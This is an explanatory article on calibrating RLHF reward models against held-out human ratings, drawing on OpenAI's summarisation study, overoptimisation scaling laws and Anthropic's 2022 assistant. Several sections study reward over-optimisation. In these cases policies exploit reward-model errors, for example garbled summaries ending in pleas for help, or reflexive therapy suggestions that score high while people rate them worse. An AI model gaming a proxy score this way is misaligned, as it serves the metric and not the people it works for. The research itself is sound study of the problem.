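# Calibrating reward models and value estimators against held-out human ratings

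## Reward models, value estimators and what it means to calibrate them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge the output of another model. Companies that build chatbots, summarisers and recommendation systems train reward models on a limited number of human judgments, then use the predictions instead of asking people for more. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

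A predictor of this kind is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people prefer an output. For example, outputs with a predicted 70% chance of winning a comparison should win about 70% of the time. Checking this requires held-out ratings, which are human judgments that the developer did not use to train the predictor.

Developers accept a substitute for human raters mainly because of the volume and cost of the ratings they would otherwise need. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors supplied the human data and that the reward model learned from their rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In that stage the policy writes new answers in every batch, and Lambert (2025), in the textbook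 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the number of batches at thousands or even millions. Lambert also puts the price of a serious preference-data effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. OpenAI also used reward-model scores to choose which version of its model went on to reinforcement learning. An error in the reward model can therefore affect both what a model learns and which version developers choose.

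### The models involved

The policy is the model being trained, whose outputs people or predictors rate. A reward model takes a prompt and a finished output and returns one number. Some papers call it a preference model when it learns from comparisons. A value estimator predicts how good the eventual result will be, either for a half-written answer or for a policy on average. An AI judge is a language model given grading instructions and the outputs to grade. The table adapts Lambert's comparison of the main types.

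| Predictor | What it scores | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A finished output | Which of two outputs people would prefer | Human comparisons |
| Outcome reward model | An output at each point | Whether the final answer will be correct | Right/wrong labels on finished answers |
| Process reward model | Each step of a chain of reasoning | Whether the step is sound | Labels on single steps |
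| Critic | An output at each point | The reward still to come | Rewards that the current policy has just earned |
| AI judge | One or more finished outputs | A grade or a verdict | General language training, sometimes graded examples |

The critic in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, is another copy of the language model that forecasts the remaining reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO makes the model's choices more likely when the reward exceeds the critic's forecast and less likely when it falls short. The reward is the reward model's score for the finished answer, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Because the critic forecasts this reward, it is not an independent check on quality.

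The critic is not trained directly on human ratings. If a reward model scores long answers one point higher than people would, a perfectly accurate critic will predict that extra point, and a developer who tests the critic against realised rewards will not detect the error. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reward models as the basis for computing value functions, and OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic from the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm, has no critic. It compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt, but if those scores come from a reward model, the average contains the same errors.

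### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

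P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score gap of zero means a 50% probability that the first response is preferred, and gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 in its favor mean 62%, 73% and 88%. Gaps add up, so if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C. Two predictions of 73% therefore imply a prediction of 88% for A against C. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, and the formula cannot represent cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

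Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log P(preferred output beats rejected output)

and the developer minimises its average over all pairs. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. If 73% of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1. The loss thus pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities.

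Overfitting can undo a reward model's calibration. Every recorded pair has a winner, and once a model has memorised the winners, it can lower its loss further by widening the gaps between winners' and losers' scores. OpenAI ran into overfitting with InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step solved the problem.

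Under this formula, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Comparisons alone therefore cannot set an absolute level, and a reward model may rank ten bad answers correctly without indicating that all ten are bad. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted its scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. This gives the scale a convenient zero point but does not measure how good the answers are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that uses such as safety gates need a further calibration layer. To set the level, a developer needs ratings on an absolute scale, such as 1 to 7, or comparisons against reference answers of known quality.

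### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the predictor scores the human-preferred output higher. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. But doubling also turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. If 73% was correct for those pairs, the model is now overconfident. A predictor can also be calibrated without discriminating much between pairs. If it gives the output it favours a 65% chance in every pair, and is right 65% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish easy pairs from hard ones.

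Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four answers. They found that better-calibrated models were usually also more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small slip can ruin the whole answer. They leave to future work how miscalibration affects a policy later trained on the models' scores.

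Researchers commonly measure calibration in three ways. A reliability diagram sorts the held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and plots, for each bin, how often the predicted event happened. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. For predictions above 50%, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. Perfect predictions score 0, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports all three for Bradley-Terry reward models, using ten bins.

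Take 1,000 held-out pairs, with each prediction stated for the output that the reward model favours.

| Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Distance (points) | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 73% | 70% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 12 | 2.4 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 4 points. More than half of it comes from the most confident fifth of the pairs, which can't be seen from the total alone. With 400 pairs in a bin, chance alone moves the observed share by about 2.5 points, so the first row shows no meaningful error, while the 12-point gap in the last row is about four times what chance would typically produce. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an expected calibration error of nearly 2 points on a sample of this size. The Brier score for the same pairs is 0.221, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.003. The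 rest reflects how evenly the raters' choices split, so a Brier score on its own is a poor measure of calibration.

For comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, found calibration errors below 0.1, or 10 points, for the reward models it examined closely. The smaller models were slightly overconfident when they gave one output a fairly high probability of being preferred. The study counts each pair in both orders, so the result doesn't depend on which output is called A.

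Good calibration across a whole sample can hide errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two different seasons. It rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other, so the pooled forecast looks perfect. A reward model could likewise score long answers too generously and short ones too harshly, yet look perfectly calibrated overall. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges. It defines a judge as calibrated to a target population if, among all pairs where the judge assigns probability q to answer A being preferred, a share q of that population's choices go to A. This definition constrains only the judge's average error at each level of q. If someone fits a reward model to the judge's verdicts, the harm depends on whether the judge's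 errors correlate with particular features of the answers.

### The simplest repair

Recalibration adjusts a finished predictor's scores and leaves the model itself alone. The simplest version fits two numbers to held-out ratings, an intercept a and a slope b:

corrected P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × gap)))

A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by shrinking the score gaps, and a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence by widening them. For the model with doubled scores, a slope of 0.5 is an exact correction. The intercept should be zero when the choice of which output to call A is arbitrary. It becomes useful when A always appears on the left of the screen or always comes from the newer policy, for example, and this biases raters or scores in one direction. For ratings on an absolute scale, the correction is predicted rating = a + b × score, where the intercept a sets the overall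 level that comparisons don't determine. It corrects the level only on average, since one intercept cannot remove a different arbitrary constant from every prompt.

For the 1,000 pairs above, with the intercept at zero, the best-fitting slope is about 0.68. The three predictions become 53%, 66% and 82%, and the error falls from 4 points to about 2.5. Some error remains because the confident pairs need a stronger correction than the middle ones, and a single slope can't fit both. The correction doesn't change ranking accuracy because it keeps the scores in the same order. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so it can correct the two groups by different amounts, but it needs more data. The developer should fit the correction on one part of the held-out ratings and measure the remaining error on another, because testing it on the ratings used to fit it will make it look more accurate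 than it is.

### Rater agreement as a ceiling

Two people who see the same pair often disagree, and when they do, no predictor can match both. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a label as one random draw from a population of opinions. If 80% of people prefer A, 20% of the labels will favour B even if nobody makes a mistake. The best possible predictor picks A every time and matches 80% of the labels.

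Developers usually estimate this ceiling from how often raters agree with each other, but the agreement rate is lower than the ceiling in most cases. On pairs that split raters 80 to 20, two random raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while the ideal predictor is right 80% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair was equally contested, the splits were about 84 to 16 and the ceiling was 84%. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the others, the ceiling was 72.6%. OpenAI's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for new labellers. The models may have been almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it, and finding out which would take several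 ratings of each pair in addition to the accuracy figures.

Accuracy ceilings also differ between projects. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. An accuracy of 65% could be close to the limit on one dataset and poor on another.

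Disagreement does not limit calibration in this way, since a prediction of 60% is exactly right for a pair that splits 60 to 40, but careless rating does distort it. Liu and colleagues model an inattentive rater as a coin flip. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, a pair that attentive raters decide 90 to 10 appears in the data as 82 to 18, and a predictor calibrated to those labels understates the attentive raters' preference. It is unclear how common careless rating is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels at 3.58% in one public dataset, HelpSteer, and 47.77% in another, SHP. The SHP estimate is so high that it probably includes a good deal of honest disagreement.

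### What happens when the scores go to work

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies a central mismatch in the method. The reward model learns to compare outputs, but the developer then uses it to train a policy. How much this harms calibration depends on how heavily the developer relies on the scores.

Best-of-N selection is the gentler use because it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. Bai and colleagues most often set N to 16 when they collected data this way. If the scores are calibrated for each prompt across their full range, selection does no harm on average, because it doesn't change the mix of outputs at any given score. If the high scores are overconfident, as in the worked example, the selected outputs will be rated lower on average than their scores predict.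 High scores are also rare in an ordinary sample, so a developer may have few held-out ratings for outputs that score that high.

In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the policy writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards the answers that scored well. After enough rounds, it may produce answers that the starting model would almost never have written and that no rater has seen. This is called distribution shift, and it changes the mix of outputs at a given score, so earlier calibration results no longer apply to them. If the score keeps rising while human ratings fall, the developer has over-optimised.

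KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL = average of log(probability of the output under the trained policy / its probability under the starting model)

The KL divergence is the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical, and log 20, or about 3, when the trained policy's outputs are typically 20 times as likely as they were under the starting model. Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, about 1.8. For InstructGPT, OpenAI subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward at every token to guard against over-optimisation. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it doesn't measure whether people still like the policy's answers.

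A developer can use human ratings to check a reward model in three ways. The first uses ratings of new pairs of responses from the old policy to test whether the reward model has learned the raters' judgments on familiar material. This is the cheapest check, and most published accuracy and calibration figures come from it. It doesn't show whether the reward model is reliable on responses from a policy that has changed since then.

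New ratings of the trained policy can fill that gap. OpenAI asked labellers to compare the largest InstructGPT model with GPT-3, the model it started from, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Developers can also use such ratings to recalibrate the reward model for its next use, alongside importance weighting, which gives more weight to old ratings of outputs that resemble the new ones.

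Ratings of later outcomes test whether the advice worked, whether the code still ran a month later, or whether a viewer was glad the next day to have watched the video. A rater who judges an answer on the spot cannot know these things, and often doesn't check even what could be checked. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model calibrated to those workers would correctly predict their preference for such answers.

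## OpenAI's summarisation model: predicted and actual preference under optimisation

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. The models were small by current standards, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the project still matters because the team trained a series of policies progressively harder against one reward model and had people judge each policy's summaries. Most later studies of over-optimisation have used another model as the judge.

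### The ratings

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post. In earlier work on the same task, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so this team supervised its labellers closely. New labellers did paid practice on a shared set of posts and learned which summary the researchers had chosen. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labellers read each one without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The team drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to track agreement, and dismissed the weakest performers.

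On pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter starting model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so labellers predicted a researcher's judgment about as well as another researcher did. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on part of the training data, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

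### Checks on held-out summaries

The reward models did well on ordinary tests. On summaries of news articles, which they had never seen in training, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer summary would have matched the labellers 62.4% of the time, which makes the model's result less impressive. When labellers improved summaries with small edits, the larger model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

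The edits also revealed a bias towards length. When an improving edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The paper's appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%, and shows no such gap for edits that lengthened the summary (89.2% and 88.6%). The team also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the padded version higher about two-thirds of the time.

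### Training harder against the same score

In the central experiment, the team took a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier round of the project and used PPO to train policies against it. The team varied the strength of the KL penalty, with weaker penalties allowing more optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The team also predicted each policy's win rate from the gaps between the reward model's scores. Comparing the predicted and actual win rates resembles reading a reliability diagram with policies in place of bins.

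Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. As the penalty weakened, actual preference fell below the prediction and then declined while the prediction kept rising, until the two were negatively related.

The paper prints samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for a change of "policy". The other samples are similar, with three question marks in the middle and usually a plea for help at the end. They still convey the gist of each post. The pleas resemble the weakness for "What should I do?", although the team did not test whether one caused the other.

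The reward model's training data, listed in the appendix, makes the failure less surprising. Only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a KL of 1.8. The most heavily optimised source was a best-of-63 selection, with a KL of about 3.2. For a summary at the 48-token limit, a KL of 250 is more than 5 per token, which means the policy was typically choosing tokens that were over a hundred times as likely under it as under the starting model.

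To train its final reward model, OpenAI added about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from policies trained against an earlier reward model, with KL divergences of up to 19. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18, within that range. Labellers preferred the smaller final model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a larger model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

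### An older metric fared worse

Before reward models, researchers commonly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often different predictors matched a labeller's preference between two summaries from the same policy.

| Predictor | Pairs from the 6.7B imitation model | Pairs from the 6.7B RLHF model |
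|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The better policy's summaries were harder to tell apart. Agreement between labellers was about ten points lower on them, though the agreement figure for that policy has a standard error of 6 points. The reward models' accuracy also dropped but stayed above chance, whereas ROUGE did no better than chance. The team also optimised each metric directly using best-of-N selection, with N up to 2,048. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, so over-optimisation is not limited to learned predictors.

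### A formula for the rise and fall

Asking people to rate dozens of policies is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded how the gold score changed.

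With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly that climb slows and reverses. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d. The gold-score formulas imply that best-of-N peaks at d = α/2β and loses the whole gain at twice that d, or four times the KL. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

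Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

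Before comparing the curves, the team rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. This is the slope correction described in the previous section, and it is the simplest fix, but the proxy and gold scores still diverged.

The paper also shows why a slope correction can't be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected gold score then rises by

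variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, and a slope of 0.5 corrects this exactly. Noise of this kind can shrink the gains from further optimisation but can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

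The formulas describe how the proxy models depart from the gold model. The gold model has its own errors, and the proxies may share some of them, because all were built on GPT-3-style models. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Later evidence

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with people. It trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO, best-of-N and a related method. Crowdworkers' comparisons were used both to train the reward model and to judge the results. As the reward-model score rose, the win rate first improved and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the ratings instead, the win rate didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. Dubois, Li and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels contributed to the fall. A crowdworker's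 choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, against 10% for GPT-4. The fall returned when they added random errors and a mix of simulated raters. Noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even though their gold model labelled pairs without noise. But a study with one consistent AI judge can understate the danger of over-optimisation.

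The formula for reinforcement learning also fits fairly well outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the results are not evidence for the logarithm in particular.

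Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much the amount of training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only about 40%. The rule also suggests increasing the KL budget in line with log M, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one forgoes possible gains. The predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments closely, even with a third of the labels flipped. The gold standard was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

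AI judges show a similar gap between test results and usefulness in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating. In one run, the policy trained with a reasoning judge climbed to 803 on a chess-style rating scale and then fell to 501, by which point a policy trained with an untrained judge was at 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller check with a different model was inconclusive.

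### Why a good calibration curve did not protect

Part of the explanation follows from the mathematics of selection. What follows is a derivation, not a finding of Stiennon, Gao or their colleagues. It starts from two formulas that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) set out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For a single prompt, the policy that makes the best possible trade-off between score and KL penalty is

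new probability = old probability × exp(score / λ) / constant

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For best-of-N, if no two outputs have the same score,

new probability = (share of old outputs scoring this high or lower)^N − (share scoring lower)^N

Both methods use only the score, so they multiply the probabilities of outputs with equal scores by the same factor (in best-of-N, if the developer breaks ties at random). The relative proportions of those outputs stay the same, and so does the average human rating at each score. Optimisation changes only how often each score occurs. If the predictor were calibrated for that prompt at every possible score, the average human rating would equal the average score, and over-optimisation could not occur.

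Optimisation produces outputs with scores at which the developer has almost no held-out human ratings. Suppose the starting model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of 1,000 held-out outputs, about one scores above 3, but the best of 1,000 outputs scores 3.2 on average. The KL-penalised optimum has an average score of √(2 × KL), which is about 4.5 at a KL of 10. Roughly four in a million of the starting model's outputs score higher than that.

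This can hide a lot. For example, the human rating could equal the score up to 2, then fall by one point for each further point of score.

| Selection | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Best of 20 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.76 |

The predictor is off by less than 0.02 on average across an ordinary held-out sample, and only 23 in 1,000 outputs fall in the region where it fails. Best-of-20 still gives a large improvement. Best-of-1,000 has a much higher predicted score than best-of-20 but half the human rating.

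Real systems have two further sources of error. First, developers usually draw one calibration curve for all prompts, where errors on different kinds of prompt can cancel out until selection changes the mix. For example, if a reward model overrates advice and underrates factual answers, and its scores for advice vary more, most of the high scores after selection will be for advice, and the curve will overestimate human preference. Second, reinforcement learning only approximates the ideal policy. PPO learns from a limited number of samples and adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so the policy may learn a habit, such as pleading for help, and produce it more often than better outputs with the same score.

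This last error may be modest under moderate optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-N policies with the same average score to be about equally good, even though PPO had moved further from the starting policy in KL. Gao and colleagues found a broadly similar relation between proxy and gold scores for the two methods. Best-of-N doesn't train the policy, so when its gold score fell, the cause must have been the unchecked high scores or the pooling of prompts.

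A developer can check part of the high range before any reinforcement learning by generating many outputs per prompt and having people rate only the top-scoring ones, but this becomes impractical fairly quickly as KL increases. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which Beirami and colleagues proved to be an upper bound. By that formula, a KL of 10 takes about 60,000 outputs per prompt, and a KL of 14, that of OpenAI's final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, takes more than three million. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-N to reach the same score.

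Another option is to keep the policy within the range of the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) changes the critic to give the lowest possible value to any token outside that range. In theory, the policy then never leaves the range, but it also can't find better outputs beyond it. To go beyond it safely, a developer needs people to rate the trained policy's outputs, as OpenAI did before its final round and Anthropic did in 2022 to test its forecast win rates.

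## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: calibration curves and forecast win rates

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train a general chat assistant. They found that their reward models' scores matched crowdworkers' choices well, and argued that the scores could therefore forecast how often people would prefer the trained assistant. But when crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different points in its training, the forecasts were much too high.

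### Whose choices the reward model learned

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies and, for the helpfulness data, picked the better one. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

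OpenAI's summarisation team had screened labellers by their agreement with researchers. Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers for how well they wrote in their conversations, guessing that good writers would also judge well. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and these crowdworkers, well below the level in OpenAI's project, comes from about 320 held-out pairs, a sample small enough that chance alone moves the figure by almost 3 points. The team also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

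Crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, and the team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. A predicted win rate of 73% therefore applies to pairs where the crowdworker had a reasonably clear favourite.

### The calibration curve

Bai and colleagues normally trained on 95% of the comparisons and tested on the other 5%. To measure calibration, they trained on 65% and held out 35%, which raised the number of test comparisons from about 7,000 to about 49,000. The extra comparisons help most in bins that contain few of them. If a bin holds 2% of the comparisons and the reward model is right about 90% of them, chance moves the observed accuracy by about 2.5 points with the smaller test set and by 1 point with the larger. According to the team's formula for helpfulness data, training on 65% of the comparisons instead of 95% lowers accuracy by less than one point.

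The team grouped the held-out pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies. For each gap, they plotted how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scored reply, alongside the frequency predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models trained and tested only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, as the higher-scored reply was chosen a little more often than predicted.

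The calibration curve depends only on the gap between two replies' scores, so it treats two excellent replies the same as two bad ones with an equal gap. A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that the model is calibrated among excellent replies. To test these separately, the team kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold, and they suggested three reasons: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high scores are usually close together.

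Accuracy would be lower for close scores even if the model were perfectly calibrated, because small score gaps produce predictions near 50%. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, although the paper later treats calibration as worse at high scores.

### From the curve to a forecast

The team used the reward model's score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they could use the calibration result to predict win rates from gains in reward. If training raised a policy's score by 1, people should prefer its replies to the starting model's about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues limited this prediction to cases where the replies resembled those in the reward model's training data, their scores lay within the range of the calibration study, and the people using the assistant resembled the crowdworkers.

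Few users are likely to resemble the crowdworkers closely enough for the forecasts to apply to them. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers on more than a third of the pairs, so a forecast that correctly predicts the crowdworkers' preferences could still be wrong about the researchers'.

Earlier in the project, when scores left the familiar range, many of the team's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. On harmful requests, the policy's scores lay in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful refusal. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

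The KL penalty did little to keep the policy within range. Its weight was 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100, which was higher than in most of these runs, reduced the policy's reward by only 0.1 points.

### Forecast and measured Elo

To compare forecasts with human choices, the team put both on the Elo scale, which chess players use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo(A) − Elo(B)) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One unit of reward-model score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A lead of 174 points means a 73% win rate, and a lead of 347 points means 88%. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to professional writers playing the same role about 57% of the time, which is a lead of about 49 points.

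The team measured the assistant's progress by having crowdworkers chat with two versions at once and pick the better reply at each turn. It counted the wins and found the Elo ratings that made those counts most probable. It then compared these ratings with three forecasts from the reward model.

| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | Conversion to Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | Existing conversations, to which the policy adds one reply | Reward model | Average score × 174 |
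| Average score in the human test | Crowdworkers' conversations with the competing versions | Reward model | Average score × 174 |
| Reward model's choices in the human test | The same | Reward model | Ratings fitted to its choices |
| Crowdworkers' choices | The same | Crowdworkers | Ratings fitted to their choices |

The naive forecast was far above the Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues offered three possible causes.

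- **Different conversations.** In the human test, the competing versions wrote every earlier reply in the conversation. For the naive forecast, other models had written the earlier replies, and the policy added only the last one.
- **Non-transitive preferences.** Because score gaps add up, a win rate of 88% for A over B and for B over C implies 98% for A over C. The true figure may well be lower, even if both 88% predictions are right.
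- **Reward-model error.** The reward model may have overrated the trained policy's replies.

Each row of the table changes one element of the row above, so the team could see where the overestimate arose. Moving from existing conversations to those in the human test removed a significant part of it. Replacing average scores with the reward model's choices made little difference. The rest came from differences between the reward model's choices and the crowdworkers' choices on the same conversations. Reward-model error could explain those differences, but so could other factors, and none of the four measurements isolates non-transitivity. A direct test of non-transitivity would compare the first and last versions and check whether the result matches the one implied by a chain of comparisons through the versions between them.

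Averaging may also have contributed, although this point follows from the formula and isn't in the paper. Suppose the trained policy leads by 4 in half of the pairs and ties in the other half. Its average lead is 2, which converts to 347 Elo points and a win rate of 88%. But if the reward model is perfectly calibrated, people will choose the policy 98% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, which averages to 74%, or about 183 Elo points.

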